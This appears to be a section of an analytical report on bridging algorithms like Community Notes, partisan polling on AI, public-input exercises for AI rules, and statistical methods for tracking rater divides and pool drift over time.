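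On balance, the gap between the parties has widened on trust in AI companies, and has plausibly widened on general pessimism about AI. The figures above on specific safety rules measure opinion only once, so they can't show a trend. If Democratic candidates do campaign on AI in 2028, the disagreement over AI will most likely become part of the party divide, as the one over civil rights eventually did in Congress. The polls of 2025 and 2026 would then show an early stage of that change.

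### What a party axis would do with these answers

Suppose that people rated statements about AI on a platform whose axis follows party, with Democrats at +1, Republicans at −1 and the neutral point at zero. Leaving out the penalties, the general average and leniency, a statement's consensus score is the midpoint of the two parties' approval, and its position is half the difference between them. The poll results above would give roughly these values:

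| Statement | Democrats | Republicans | Consensus score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Guarantee an off switch | 88% | 83% | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Coordinate regulation with other countries | about 60% | about 40% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
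| An invented party-line statement | 95% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.45 |

None of the real statements is positioned close to the party-line one, even those on which the pollsters found a sharp party difference. Party accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers on the pace of AI, compared with about 81% for the party-line statement. (For the pace of AI, the total variance across both parties is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.23, of which the gap between them contributes 0.11² = 0.012.)

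The other 95% is disagreement within each party. The 24% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans who don't think AI is moving too fast agree on this question, but the axis puts them on opposite sides. Their dissent only lowers the average, so the majority decides, as it does on any divide the axis misses.

A platform that published only consensus scores would also have hidden the two parties' separation on trust in AI companies. Between 2024 and 2026, the score of the statement "I have little confidence in AI companies" would have stayed at about 0.59, while its position moved from roughly zero to 0.06.

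These figures come from polls of the whole public, and the party gaps among volunteer raters could be larger.

It is less clear whether the 95% contains a second divide or just many individual differences. An axis exists when the same people answer many questions in a similar way, such as being wary of AI in medicine, in schools and at work. The poll results show how many people in each group gave each answer, but not whether the same people were wary each time. Pollsters also asked mostly about policy. None of the questions above concerns what a chatbot should refuse to do, or whether an AI system has moral status, a question on which religious belief might well matter more than party.

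### Notes on AI in Community Notes

AI looks like one of the least divisive subjects on Community Notes, which offers ratings instead of poll answers. *Two Fault Lines* identified 42,665 notes on AI and technology. Their average distance from zero on the main axis was 0.284, compared with 0.530 for immigration. X published 21.7% of them, twice the rate for all notes. Only scams and cryptocurrency had higher rates among the ten topics.

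However, these notes correct factual claims and do not state how AI should behave. Two people who disagree about whether chatbots should give medical advice can easily agree that a video is fake. The researchers assigned topics by keyword, so the AI category probably includes many notes that only point out that a picture is AI-generated.

AI notes average −0.056 on the second axis, which the researchers link to trust in institutions. This is about the same as the average for scams. It is only weak evidence that AI notes don't split raters along that axis, because notes on opposite sides cancel out in an average.

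AI notes also have little influence on where the axis points. Notes on elections and on Israel and Gaza are more than five times as numerous and divide raters more. A dispute about how AI should behave would have to produce many more notes, or much sharper disagreement, before the model could detect it from this source.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and CIP asked members of the public directly how AI should behave, and Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes the results. They recruited about 1,000 American adults through a survey company, aiming to match the population by age, gender, income and region, and screened for some familiarity with AI. The participants used Polis to vote on rules for a chatbot and could add their own.

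Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 votes each. A typical participant therefore voted on about 3% of the statements, so the table of votes was mostly empty, like that of Community Notes.

Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups, which agreed on most statements. Anthropic then built a constitution from the statements with high group-informed consensus, a measure that requires agreement in every group. About half of its content overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written itself. The statements that did not reach consensus included one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare.

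That disagreement sounds like one between left and right, but only asking people their party would show whether the two groups were Democrats and Republicans. Polis never produces fewer than two groups, so it would have produced two even if opinion had been spread evenly.

The finished constitution doesn't record the divide either. It was designed to include statements that both groups approved of, so the ones that divided them are missing. Anthropic compared a model trained on this constitution with one trained on the company's own. The exercise had only one round, so neither it nor the model comparison can show whether the two groups would still exist a year later.

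### Aligned

Aligned came closer to applying Community Notes to AI. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and one of them built Aligned, a platform where people propose and rate guidelines for how a model should behave. Its scoring method, modelled on Community Notes, picks out the guidelines with broad support. In *Aligned* (2023), Shaotran, Pesok and colleagues reported that initial tests with 680 participants produced a constitution of 30 guidelines with 93% overall support.

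The 93% is hard to interpret because the platform selected guidelines that people supported, which partly explains the high support in the final set. Identifying what people disagreed about would require the ratings of the rejected guidelines.

Such agreement also gives a bridging algorithm little variation from which to estimate its axis. If 93% of people approve of an item, the variance of its ratings is 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.065, about a quarter of the 0.25 for an item that splits the raters in half. When most items have such broad approval, the axis depends on the few contested ones, and adding or removing a handful of those could rotate it. Community Notes has a steady supply of political disputes that keep its axis stable, which a platform for widely accepted guidelines would lack.

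### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI has since run its own public input exercises on the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In February 2025, it described pilot studies in which around 1,000 people each reviewed examples of model behaviour and proposed rules. In August, it published a larger report, *Collective alignment* (2025), for which it surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide on how models should behave and compared their views with the Model Spec. OpenAI concluded that they largely agreed with the document. Where they didn't, it adopted some changes and deferred or set aside others.

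LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports 80% agreement and says that participants were originally from more than 50 countries and varied in age, education and AI use. The mix is broader than in the American exercises, but a little over 1,000 participants is an average of only about 20 per country, which is too few to find the main divide in any of them.

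OpenAI measured how much people agreed with a document, the Model Spec, rather than how much opponents agreed with each other. The same score can occur with or without a divide. Suppose that 100 people each judge ten rules, and 80% of their judgments agree with the Model Spec. Everyone might reject two rules, with the pair varying from person to person, or 80 people might accept all ten rules while the other 20 reject all ten. Only the second case contains a divide, and the 20 people in the minority would have reason to think that the document was written for somebody else.

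The company returned to the subject in January 2026 with *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a study of why people prefer one answer over another. It paired contested prompts with rubrics (explicit criteria for judging an answer) drawn from what the participants valued. Scores based on these rubrics predicted how people outside the original data ranked the answers. They also showed differences in behaviour among models of the GPT-5 family.

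This is the most useful of OpenAI's exercises for studying divides. A rating shows only that two people disagree, while a rubric can show that one of them wanted the model to be cautious and the other wanted it to respect the user's choice. If the same people's reasons recurred across many prompts, those reasons would roughly define an axis. Other researchers could look for one in the released data, and Hitzig and colleagues invite them to extend the method to new prompts and populations.

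### One round at a time

None of these exercises is a continuous bridging process, in which people keep rating rules for AI and the scores keep updating. Anthropic's was one round, Aligned was a prototype, and OpenAI changed its method between 2025 and 2026, so its two rounds can't be compared to measure change over time. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes the Spec as evolving and mentions investing in public feedback mechanisms such as collective alignment, but the company still chooses when to ask, whom to ask and what to adopt.

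X and Meta run bridging algorithms with no closing date, but they apply them to notes about posts. Tang's proposed Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback would extend the method to AI models. For now, the three projects' votes come from different people on different questions, so nobody can track an axis of disagreement about AI's behaviour from one project to the next.

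## How to tell a change of axis from a change of raters

The public-input projects on AI share neither participants nor questions, so nobody can put their results on a common axis. But on a platform that runs continuously, some raters, and sometimes some items, appear in more than one year's data. Researchers can use this overlap to work out whether the axis has moved, the raters have been replaced or people have changed their minds.

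### Why two fits need linking

Fitting the model separately to last year's and this year's ratings may give positions with opposite signs, different scales and different neutral points, and the two axes may capture different disagreements. The neutral point can move even if the pool mean does not, because the fraction *s* in the theorem by Gamba and colleagues depends on the numbers of raters and notes. The scale can change as raters accumulate ratings, because the penalties then pull their positions less strongly towards zero.

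Raters who appear in both fits can show what happened. Here are five of them:

| Rater | Last year's fit | This year's fit | This year's fit in last year's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.4 |

The first four seem to have moved a long way, but they all lie on one straight line:

this year's position = 0.1 − 0.5 × last year's position

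The axis has flipped sign, its scale has halved and its neutral point has moved, but these four raters have kept their positions relative to one another. Reversing the formula gives the last column, where only rater 5 has changed sides.

The notes need converting too. Suppose a note has a consensus score of 0.42 and a position of −0.4 in this year's fit. In last year's units, its position is 0.2 and its score is 0.42 + 0.1 × (−0.4) = 0.38. The predicted ratings are the same in both sets of units, but only this year's score reaches X's threshold of 0.40.

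If the axis has turned towards a different disagreement, the raters' positions will scatter around the line. Some scatter is normal because every position is an estimate. To measure this noise, a researcher can split one year's ratings into random halves, fit each half and correlate the positions. If such checks put the reliability of each year's positions at 0.9 and the correlation between years is 0.72, correcting for noise gives 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8, so the axis has probably turned somewhat.

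Raters' positions also depend on which notes are included. When *Two Fault Lines* left out notes on COVID and Ukraine, raters' positions on the main axis correlated at only 0.63 with their positions in the full fit, though both fits used the same data release. A similar correlation between two years would therefore be weak evidence that opinion had shifted.

### Links through people

Political scientists faced this problem before rating platforms did. Congress votes on new bills every term, so the bills can't link one term's scale to the next, but many members serve in both terms. Poole and Rosenthal used these members to place legislators from different periods on one scale. Their model lets each member's position move only in a straight line over time. A senator who served with one colleague in the 1950s and another in the 1970s therefore helps to compare those colleagues, even though they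 never voted on the same bill.

Linking through people can't detect a change that everyone makes together. If every continuing member moved the same distance to the right, the votes could look the same as if nobody had moved and the bills had changed. The method therefore has to assume something about how members move, and the simplest assumption is that the average position of continuing members stays the same.

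Long chains are also less reliable than short ones. If every rater has a 60% chance of continuing from one year to the next, only about 13% of the first year's raters remain after four years (0.6⁴), which leaves few for a direct comparison. A researcher can instead link each year to the next, but the errors accumulate. With an independent error of 0.02 in each link, the typical error after ten links is about 0.06.

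*Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo for the U.S. Supreme Court, 1953–1999* (Martin and Quinn, 2002) uses a more flexible model of change, in which a justice's position each term is the previous term's position plus a random step. Positions can move in either direction but usually change gradually. The researcher has to choose the likely size of the steps. Setting it too small smooths over real changes, while setting it too large makes a few unusual cases look like a change of mind.

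A bridging algorithm could do something similar by penalizing a rater's distance from their previous position instead of from zero. This would keep the sign, scale and neutral point roughly stable between runs. It would also stop the model from pulling established raters toward neutral in months when they rate little. But it would make the axis slow to follow a sudden change, such as the one over slavery in the 1850s.

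### Links through items

Items can link the two periods if people from both have judged the same ones. Bailey (2007), in *Comparable Preference Estimates across Time and Institutions for the Court, Congress, and Presidency*, looked for such judgements outside the ordinary voting record. When a justice writes that an earlier court decided a case wrongly, this works like a vote on the old case. So does a president's or senator's public position on a Supreme Court case, which connects politicians with justices.

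Most Community Notes are about the news of the day, so few get ratings a year apart. A platform could create the overlap by showing current raters a sample of old items. Items would be easier to reuse on a platform where people rate statements about AI, because a statement such as "a chatbot should tell users when it is unsure" doesn't depend on current events.

Old notes can still help to locate the neutral point. X's table retains past ratings, so two successive fits include many notes whose ratings are the same in both. As derived earlier, moving the neutral point changes a note's score by the size of the move times the note's position. If old notes at −0.4, 0 and 0.4 change by −0.04, 0 and +0.04, the neutral point has moved by about 0.1 towards the positive side. The estimate is approximate because the model also uses newer ratings to update the positions of the people who rated those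 notes.

Repeated items are useful only if they still mean the same thing. Test designers reuse some questions from year to year to put scores on a common scale, but a reused question can become easier if schools start to teach its subject or if the answer leaks. They call this item parameter drift and check for it by looking for questions that have changed differently from the rest.

Suppose a platform repeats five statements after a year, and approval rises by 0.05, 0.04, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.30. The average rise is 0.10, but only 0.05 without the fifth statement. That statement has probably changed in meaning, or an event has changed what people think about its subject in particular. This check relies on most of the statements being stable, so it would miss a change that affected them all equally.

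### Replacement and opinion change

Once the positions are on a common scale, a change in the pool mean can be split into replacement, the part due to different people being in the pool, and opinion change, the part due to the same people changing position.

A hypothetical pool of raters has a mean of 0. Over a year, the 60% of raters who stay move from an average of 0 to 0.05. The other 40%, who also averaged 0, leave, and the same number of new raters, averaging 0.45, replace them.

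opinion change = 0.6 × (0.05 − 0) = 0.03

replacement = 0.4 × (0.45 − 0) = 0.18

The mean rises by 0.21, and replacement accounts for 86% of the rise. In the earlier example, note B overtook note A once the pool mean passed 0.2. Here, neither replacement nor opinion change alone would be enough to make note B overtake note A.

The split depends slightly on which group the newcomers are compared with. This version compares them with the people they replaced. Comparing them with the stayers' new average of 0.05 instead gives 0.16 for replacement and 0.05 for opinion change. The total is still 0.21, but a researcher should state which comparison they used.

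The choice of scale matters more. Assume that *s* is one half, so that the algorithm's neutral point moves from 0 to 0.105. Three researchers could then describe the same year differently:

| Scale | Stayers' average change | Newcomers' average position | Opinion change | Replacement | Change in pool mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positions | +0.050 | 0.450 | +0.030 | +0.180 | +0.210 |
| Each fit's own neutral point | −0.055 | 0.345 | −0.033 | +0.138 | +0.105 |
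| Linked on the assumption that stayers did not move | 0 | 0.400 | 0 | +0.160 | +0.160 |

Someone who compares the raw fits would conclude that the raters who stayed moved left, when they moved right. Linking the fits through these raters corrects the neutral point only partly, and it assumes that their average opinion did not change. To measure opinion change, the researcher has to fix the neutral point some other way, such as through repeated items.

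The calculation also assumes that people who leave drop out of the table. X fits ratings going back to the launch, so a person who stops rating still has a position. If all 40 leavers in a pool of 100 remained in the table, it would hold 140 people with a mean position of 0.15. In such a system, departures affect the current ratings long before they shift the axis much.

When a split shows that the stayers moved, the items could still be the cause. In the football example, Alex and Maria ended up on the same side because of twenty notes about video refereeing. Refitting the model without those notes would put them on opposite sides again, which would show that the new subject caused the change. Similarly, if the axis returns to its old direction when the newcomers are removed, their arrival probably turned it.

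### A measured case from Reddit

Online discussions of Brexit show how large turnover can be. Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026), in *Brexit Means Brexit*, studied 871,955 posts and comments on the subreddit r/Brexit from November 2015 to February 2021. They divided these years into 27 periods, each beginning with a political event. A language model trained on posts that people had labelled by hand classified each submission as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither. For every user in every period, the researchers then calculated a measure that simplifies to

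polarity = pro / (pro + neither) − anti / (anti + neither)

It runs from −1 (anti-Brexit) to +1 (pro-Brexit). A user with two pro-Brexit comments and three of neither kind scores 0.4.

Most users (70.5%) appeared in only one period, and fewer than 1% stayed active for three or more periods in a row. Users who left looked slightly more polarised than those who stayed, but this was an artefact. Someone who posts a single partisan comment scores −1 or +1, and most people who posted only once never came back. After the researchers controlled for activity and the number of people a user interacted with, polarity had almost no relationship with staying (odds ratio 0.98, where 1 means no relationship). An increase of one standard deviation in activity doubled the odds of staying.

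Rizoiu and colleagues conclude that the polarisation dynamics in the data come more from differences in who stays active than from changes of opinion. They did not divide a trend in average opinion into the parts due to replacement and to opinion change, so the study doesn't show what share of any trend came from departures. If leaving is unrelated to stance, departures alone would not move the average, and any replacement effect would have to come from newcomers' views.

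Their evidence that the remaining users seldom change their minds is also indirect. A user's current polarity was the best predictor of their later polarity, but this would also be true if everybody moved by the same amount. Some periods lasted only about a week, and 28% of the users who missed the next period came back later. The researchers acknowledge that longer periods would give a lower turnover figure.

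The study still suggests caution when linking fits through the raters they share. Returning users took a side more often than active users in general (54% against 42%), but held it less strongly. If Community Notes is similar, the raters who connect one year with the next are busy and atypical, and the axis could look steadier among them than among other raters.

### Comparisons over time in Community Notes

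Most large studies of the Community Notes axis, such as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's, use a single snapshot. *Two Fault Lines* lists the lack of analysis over time among its limitations. Two studies follow raters' positions over time, but both focus on the effects of rule changes in 2022, and neither was designed to measure whether the axis turned.

Bertani and colleagues fitted the model separately for each month from July 2021 to September 2022 and did not link the fits. They tracked how clearly the raters formed two peaks, using

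bimodality coefficient = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

where skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is and kurtosis how heavy its tails are. A value above 0.555 suggests two peaks. Flipping the sign, stretching the scale or moving the neutral point leaves the coefficient unchanged, so these monthly values are comparable without linking. It declined after the bridging algorithm arrived in March 2022, though for raters it stayed above 0.555.

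The coefficient can't show whether the two peaks are the same two camps each month. It also depends on how much people rate. In the June 2026 data, *Two Fault Lines* found a coefficient of 0.378 for all raters but 0.641 for those with at least 100 ratings, because the penalty pulls occasional raters towards the middle. An influx of new raters can therefore make a pool look less divided even if no one has changed their mind.

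When Bertani and colleagues looked only at people present in both periods, they also found changes that newcomers had partly hidden. Among these stayers, 44.6% of the links between contributors were negative after the switch, compared with 39% when newcomers were included. The stayers' leniency also changed significantly, while the average leniency of the whole pool did not.

Alimohammadi and colleagues refit their model weekly and kept the sign consistent by always making the larger camp negative. This worked in their data, where the larger camp had 58% to 63% of raters. In an evenly divided pool, a few new raters could change which camp was larger, and every rater would appear to switch sides.

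Between October 2022 and January 2023, raters who started before October moved 0.049 towards the larger camp on average, while newer raters moved 0.003 the other way. A rotated axis could have affected the gap between these groups, just as it could have affected the smaller camp's shares. The 0.049 could also include a shift in the neutral point, so it doesn't directly measure how far the early raters' opinions moved.

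An outside scale would be a better test. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the axis with the politicians that people follow. Repeating that comparison on each year's ratings would show whether the axis's match with party was weakening, though deleted posts would make this harder for earlier years.

### What X's public data allow

Each rating in X's public data has a timestamp, so if a release goes back to 2021, a researcher can reconstruct an earlier table by discarding everything after a given date, as Alimohammadi and colleagues did. Because the release does not include the positions X calculated, reconstructing the axis also requires the version of the code X was using at the time.

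Telling a change of axis from a change of raters became much harder in 2026. X keeps only its most recent release online, and the July release that *Two Fault Lines* had to use was much smaller than the June one. After the usual filtering, it had about a quarter as many ratings, 718,000 notes instead of 2.33 million, and 531,000 raters instead of 1.07 million. The paper gives no reason for the reduction. Researchers can no longer repeat its full analysis from the public files.

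The smaller release also changes the results. In the two-axis model, the first axis accounted for 57.4% of the variation in note positions in the June data and 53.8% in the July data. This drop comes from the change in the files, not from three weeks of drift among the raters.

Outsiders who want to track the axis from now on will therefore need their own dated copies of the ratings, notes, status history and code. Some archives exist, including a curated dataset from Mohammadi and colleagues that covers the program's first four years. Pettis, a media researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wrote a script to download X's files every day and put them in public storage, because he feared Twitter might soon fail. Unlike a single release, daily copies also show when X adds or removes data.

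## Ways to change who counts and which divides count

An operator can use dated copies of the data to detect that a rater pool or an axis has moved, but correcting this requires changing the system. The operator can change whose ratings count, which disagreements the model represents, or how the model sets its neutral point. Most of these changes leave the model with fewer usable ratings.

### Randomly sampled raters

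Contributors normally choose which notes to rate, so a group that wants a note published can have its members rate it. Selvam and colleagues used X's past production data to test this tactic against the matrix factorization alone. They found that up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes could have passed the threshold with fewer than ten strategic ratings.

In unusual cases, a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. The score is the height of the note's line at the neutral point, and a rejection from far out on the supporters' side can tilt the line and raise it there. Five approvals from raters at 0.5 give a note a consensus score of 0.44. If a sixth rater at +1 rejects it, the score rises to 1.50. X's position limit would still block this note because its position moves from 1.1 to −1.2, so an attacker would need a more careful mix of ratings.

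X has added a check that uses randomly sampled raters. According to the Community Notes account, it targets notes that are about to receive Helpful status but get a significantly lower score from those raters. Selvam and colleagues, who helped build the check and had deployed it by July 2026, call it population sample filtering. The name suggests that X withholds notes that fail.

The check makes sense because a group can choose which notes its members rate but not whom X samples. If the group makes up 1% of the people X draws from, it should supply about 1% of the sampled ratings, even when it supplies most of the other ratings. Selvam and colleagues conclude that the filter can support note quality and limit attacks, though they are evaluating their own defence.

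The sample has to be large enough to show a difference, because a small one can reveal a blatant campaign but not a slight lean. According to *Two Fault Lines*, the median note has 37 ratings. If one in ten came from the sample, that note would have about four sampled ratings. If the true approval rate is 70%, the typical sampling error is 23 percentage points with four ratings, 9 points with 25 and 5 points with 100.

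As announced, the check can only hold notes back. It would not have restored the note about Jacqueline Kennedy, which lost its status after an appeal on Telegram. If X draws the sample from existing contributors, the sampled raters will share the pool's leanings. The check would then protect individual notes against a sudden rush of raters, but the pool could still drift.

### Limits on coordinated and very active raters

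X also looks for coordination in the ratings themselves. Social Media Today quotes X as saying that ratings with anomalous correlations no longer help a note reach Helpful status. The outlet interprets this to mean that X counts coordinated ratings as if they all came from one person.

People who share a viewpoint can rate alike without coordinating, so a strict detector of coordinated rating could discard honest ratings. It could avoid this by allowing for how much agreement raters' positions already predict. But with a single axis, people on the same side of a divide that the axis misses would still look suspiciously similar.

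A cap on very active raters would reduce their influence whether or not they coordinate. Each person can rate a note only once, so these raters have no extra weight on any single note, but rating many notes gives them more influence over where the axis points. *Two Fault Lines* finds that the most active tenth of raters cast 61.5% of all ratings, and warns that a small core of heavy raters may set the axis's shape.

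If a platform capped each person's total weight at 500 ratings by scaling down the ratings of anyone with more, the busiest 1% of raters would go from 23.1% of the total to roughly 4%, based on the figures in *Two Fault Lines*. The next 9% average about 850 ratings each, so the cap would affect many of them too. Altogether, it would remove more than a third of the weight of all ratings.

The evidence for such a cap is thin. Nudo and colleagues showed that many note statuses depend on the busiest raters, but not that the notes would be better without them. Those raters might be partisan, or they might check sources more carefully than others do. A cap could also encourage them to open second accounts, although X's phone verification makes this harder.

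### Survey weights and recruited panels

Pollsters correct a lopsided sample by weighting each person by their group's share of the public divided by its share of the sample. In the earlier example, 26 newcomers at +1 joined a balanced pool of 100, which was enough to put the weaker note B ahead of note A. If the original pool had 50 people at +1 and 50 at −1, there are now 76 and 50. Weights of 0.83 and 1.26 would return the pool mean to zero and put A back ahead of B.

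Weighting makes the scores noisier, because a few people with large weights have a lot of influence. Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of ratings:

effective ratings = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

If the public is evenly split but 100 raters are split 70–30, weighting the raters to match the public leaves the equivalent of 84 ratings. With a 90–10 split, it leaves only 36.

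Weights also require information about who the raters are, which Community Notes does not reveal. X could instead use the rater positions its algorithm learns, but that would be circular, because those positions are measured from the neutral point that the weights are meant to correct. Weights cannot remove differences between volunteers and other people in the same group either. A Republican who rates notes every day may have different views from one who has never heard of the program.

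Random selection addresses the self-selection of volunteers more directly, but it yields fewer ratings. Taiwan's exercise on scam advertisements brought together 447 people. If each of them judged 34 items, the average in Collective Constitutional AI, they would give about 15,000 ratings, enough for about 410 notes to get 37 ratings each, the Community Notes median. Human writers submit at least 54,000 notes a month, so a panel of this size couldn't replace the volunteers.

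A panel is much better suited to statements about AI, because the organiser can limit the number of statements. The roughly 1,000 people in Collective Constitutional AI gave each statement an average of 34 votes, nearly as many as the median note receives on X. An organiser could recruit a new panel in the same way every few months and compare its scores with those of earlier panels, as pollsters do.

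People can still decline an invitation, and those who accept may be unusually interested in the subject. The organiser also has to decide which public to sample. For an AI model with users in many countries, a panel of Americans and a panel of the model's users could give different answers.

### Weighting raters by how well they track the consensus

Goyal and colleagues change how much each rater's judgement counts rather than the mix of viewpoints. They multiply the note's consensus score in the Community Notes formula by a quality sensitivity number for each rater and leave the other terms unchanged.

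Every rater starts with a sensitivity of 1, which gives the ordinary formula. The fit raises sensitivity for raters whose ratings rise and fall with the consensus scores, after accounting for their leniency and position. It lowers sensitivity for raters who rate at random, always give the same rating, or judge only by which side a note is on. Each note's score then becomes an average weighted by sensitivity.

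Goyal and colleagues tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Weights varied moderately, from 0.48 at the first percentile to 1.01 at the median and 1.45 at the 99th. To check whether sensitivity was a stable trait, they split each person's ratings into random halves and measured it in both. The correlation between halves was 0.41 for everyone with at least 20 ratings and 0.89 for those with at least 500.

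On heavily rated notes, the method needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the standard model to reach the same accuracy. In simulated attacks, where raters on one side rejected good notes from the other, the targeted scores moved 8–39% less than under the standard model.

The first test measured accuracy as closeness to the same model's later estimate, so a model that quickly settled on a wrong answer would score well. Goyal and colleagues therefore also generated artificial ratings of notes with known quality. The weighting cut the error from 0.194 to 0.143 when 30% of raters ignored quality, but only from 0.107 to 0.101 when none did.

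One objection is that someone has to decide which people count more. Goyal and colleagues reply that their method aggregates information and is not a vote, and that weighting people by demonstrated accuracy is standard for that purpose. This is reasonable for a note about whether a video is fake, but less so for a statement about how a chatbot should behave, since there may be no fact to be accurate about. If there isn't, the method would give more weight to people whose preferences are common.

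The method might also reward conformity. Goyal and colleagues answer that a rater's position absorbs ideological disagreement, so it doesn't lower the rater's sensitivity. This holds only for disagreement that the axis represents. Suppose an axis misses a divide on which 80% of raters are on one side. On some notes the two sides give opposite ratings, and on all other notes everyone agrees. Without penalties, the first fit would give these weights:

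| Share of notes on the missed divide | Weight of a majority rater | Weight of a minority rater |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 1.06 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 1.18 | 0.29 |

The new weights also shift the scores toward the majority's view. When the minority's share is 20%, the score of a note that the majority likes rises from 0.80 to 0.84, which makes the minority look even less sensitive to quality in the next round. The method therefore strengthens the majority rule that already applies when the algorithm misses a divide.

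Goyal and colleagues also tested weights based on how predictable raters are, as Alimohammadi and colleagues propose, and found that these weights rose sharply with raters' partisanship.

The operator also has to choose how much influence new raters start with. Goyal and colleagues start them at 1, which gives them normal influence until the data justify a change. They point out that starting at 0 would make raters earn their influence, which would resist manipulation better but slow scoring. It would also make the consensus respond more slowly to new kinds of raters.

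### Separate models for regions and topics

X already gives some groups and subjects their own axis. According to Community Notes, the Core model covers places where the program is well established, such as the United States, and an Expansion model adds places where it launched recently. For the topic models, X's engineers list seed terms for a topic, then train a classifier to assign other posts to it. X reconciles the results of all the models to decide a note's status.

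For immigration, elections and guns, a separate axis would be almost the same as the left–right axis. *Two Fault Lines* found that notes about Ukraine and Russia vary most in a direction 43 degrees from the left–right axis, so a model fitted only to those notes would learn an axis about halfway between that axis and the second divide. Agreement across the second divide would then matter as well as agreement between left and right.

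These models cover few of the small language communities that might need them. X had published 149 of the 1,921 Greek-script notes in the June 2026 data, none on the basis of a group model. X's records listed no modelling group for 1,885 of the 1,921. A Greek model would also have little data, because the median Greek note has 19 ratings.

*Two Fault Lines* recommends recruiting more raters in these languages and suggests that machine translation could let other people rate the notes. It advises against a lower threshold for small pools, because a coordinated group is easiest to assemble in a small, close community. Where the pool is too small for bridging, it recommends fact-checking that doesn't depend on bridging.

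Splitting the data also makes each pool easier to shift. In the earlier example, note B overtook note A when newcomers on one side equalled about a quarter of the existing pool. That is about 250,000 people in a pool of a million but only 500 in a pool of 2,000. A regional or topic model can therefore drift faster, though it represents local disagreement better.

A new dispute, such as one over how chatbots should behave, gets its own axis only after X has defined a topic for it by listing seed terms, and after enough people have rated notes about it.

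### More than one axis

Adding axes lets one model represent several disagreements without splitting the data. The operator then has to decide whether a note needs agreement across every divide or only one. For example, suppose three notes are each rated by equal numbers of people on the left and right, and trust in institutions is equally common on both sides. In this example, a note bridges a divide if at least 60% of the people on each side approve of the note.

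| Note | Left | Right | Trust institutions | Distrust institutions | Party rule | Both divides | Either divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly liked | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| Splits raters by party | 100% | 20% | 60% | 60% | Withhold | Withhold | Publish |
| Splits raters by trust | 60% | 60% | 100% | 20% | Publish | Withhold | Publish |

The stricter rule protects both minorities, while the looser one would publish notes that most of one party rejects, which the bridging algorithm was supposed to prevent.

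Publication rates in *Two Fault Lines* suggest how much each rule would change. Among notes with at least 50 ratings, X published 18.3% overall. It published 9.5% of those that united left and right but split raters on the second axis, and 0.45% of those that united raters on the second axis but split left and right. Requiring agreement on both axes could block the notes X published from the first group. Accepting agreement on either axis could allow more notes from the second group, which contains the most partisan notes.

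Extra axes also need more ratings. Goyal and colleagues repeated their experiment with two axes instead of one and measured how far a note's early score was from the same model's later score. The error is 0 if the two sets of scores match perfectly and about 2 if they are unrelated. "Weighted" means the model also used their quality sensitivity.

| Ratings on the note | One axis | Two axes | One axis, weighted | Two axes, weighted |
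|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.961 | 0.592 | 0.692 |
| 20 | 0.468 | 0.543 | 0.328 | 0.370 |
| 40 | 0.249 | 0.275 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| 80 | 0.132 | 0.135 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| 160 | 0.073 | 0.066 | 0.033 | 0.038 |

In the unweighted models, adding a second axis made early scores less stable, but the difference had nearly disappeared by 80 ratings. By interpolation, two axes with 20 ratings were about as accurate as one axis with 17. This loss is modest for a popular note, but the median note never gets near 80 ratings. The experiment included only notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, so it doesn't show how well the two-axis model scores notes that never get many.

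Goyal and colleagues defend the single axis by pointing out that one axis explains most votes in the US Congress, though strong parties can produce that pattern even when members disagree on several issues. Their own results weaken their other argument, that extra axes would fit noise. With one axis, the average squared error on unseen ratings was 0.082. Weighting raters reduced it to 0.079, while adding a second axis instead reduced it to 0.071. The two changes can also be combined, and the weighted two-axis model had more stable scores than the ordinary one-axis model at every number of ratings.

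### Groups fixed in advance

An operator can avoid a learned axis by defining the groups in advance, for example by age, party or religion, and requiring each one to approve. A statement's score could then be its approval in the group that supports it least. This score does not depend on a neutral point, and the groups stay the same when the rater pool or the mix of items changes.

The result depends heavily on which groups the organiser names. Pew's February 2026 survey asked whether AI would have a negative impact on society. Using the groups compared earlier, the lowest share that agreed would change as the list of groups grew:

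| Groups that must all agree | Lowest share in any group |
|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 37% |
| Also women and men | 36% |
| Also youngest and oldest adults | 35% |
| Also lower and upper income | 33% |
| Also White and Asian adults | 24% |

A long list of groups gives small groups a veto, and it lowers the score even when approval is the same in every group. Suppose that 70% of people in each group approve of a statement, and the organiser asks 50 people in each of 20 groups. The lowest group result will be around 58% by chance alone. The organiser therefore needs bigger samples as the list grows, or a rule that allows for sampling error.

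Fixed groups can also miss a new divide. If 70% of every age group, party and religion approves of a statement and 30% opposes it, the statement passes, and the minority gets no more protection than it would from a learned axis that missed the divide. A learned axis may eventually turn towards the new divide, but fixed groups stay the same until someone revises the list.

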